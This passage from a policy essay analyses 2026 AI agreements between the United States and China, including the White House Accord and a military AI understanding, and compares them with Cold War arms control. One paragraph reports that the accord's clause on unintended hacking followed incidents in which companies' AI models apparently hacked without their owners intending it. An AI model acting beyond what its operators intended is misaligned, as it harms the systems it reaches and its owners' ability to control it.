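Other countries have started to join groups formed around China and the United States. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai. The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and works on supplies of chips and rare earths. Either group might eventually share some of the benefits of AI among its members, but neither gives China or the United States any say over what the other does with its most powerful AI systems.

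### What came early, and what did not

| Agreement in 2026 | Limits on use | Limits on spread | Division of power | Limits on speed | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September) | None | None | None | None | Little to check |
| White House Accord (September) | Only on what models do unintentionally | None | None | None | Internal and outside auditors, who report to each company's board |
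| US–China understanding on military AI (November) | A human must be involved in major operations | None | None | None | Neither side has explained any |

All three came before anyone could fully control advanced AI, so rivals can agree on some things before alignment is solved. The record gives much less reason to expect ambitious early agreements. The parties accepted terms that required little of them, and left out terms that would have restricted the leading party or given the trailing party a guarantee.

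Unreliable AI seems to have helped bring about the accord. Mascellino connects its clause on unintended hacking to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. If their models had worked perfectly, the companies might never have signed anything at the White House. This somewhat supports the view that fear of AI makes agreement easier. But the same fear produced an agreement about making AI work as intended, with almost nothing about what its owners may do with it. Once companies solve the first problem, most of the accord will have served its purpose, and the problem of how owners use AI will remain.

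Fear of unreliable AI also did not persuade Trump to accept limits that might make the United States lose its lead. Better alignment would not remove that objection, and might strengthen it by making the lead more useful. Anyone who expects broad agreements to follow naturally from progress in alignment has to explain why that progress would make the leading country want them more.

Weak agreements can grow into stronger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and accepted the first limits on their own long-range missiles in 1972. If AI agreements followed that pattern, an incident channel would be a normal first step, and limits on the strongest powers would come last. But the two countries took nine years to get from the hotline to missile limits, and they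 needed a near-catastrophe to start. Governments may have less time with AI, and it would be reckless to count on a crisis that frightens everyone without doing much damage.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could put the military understanding into a single text that both governments publish and that defines a major operation. They could also add the promise suggested in the previous section, not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. That promise would still restrict both governments once their AI reliably followed instructions.
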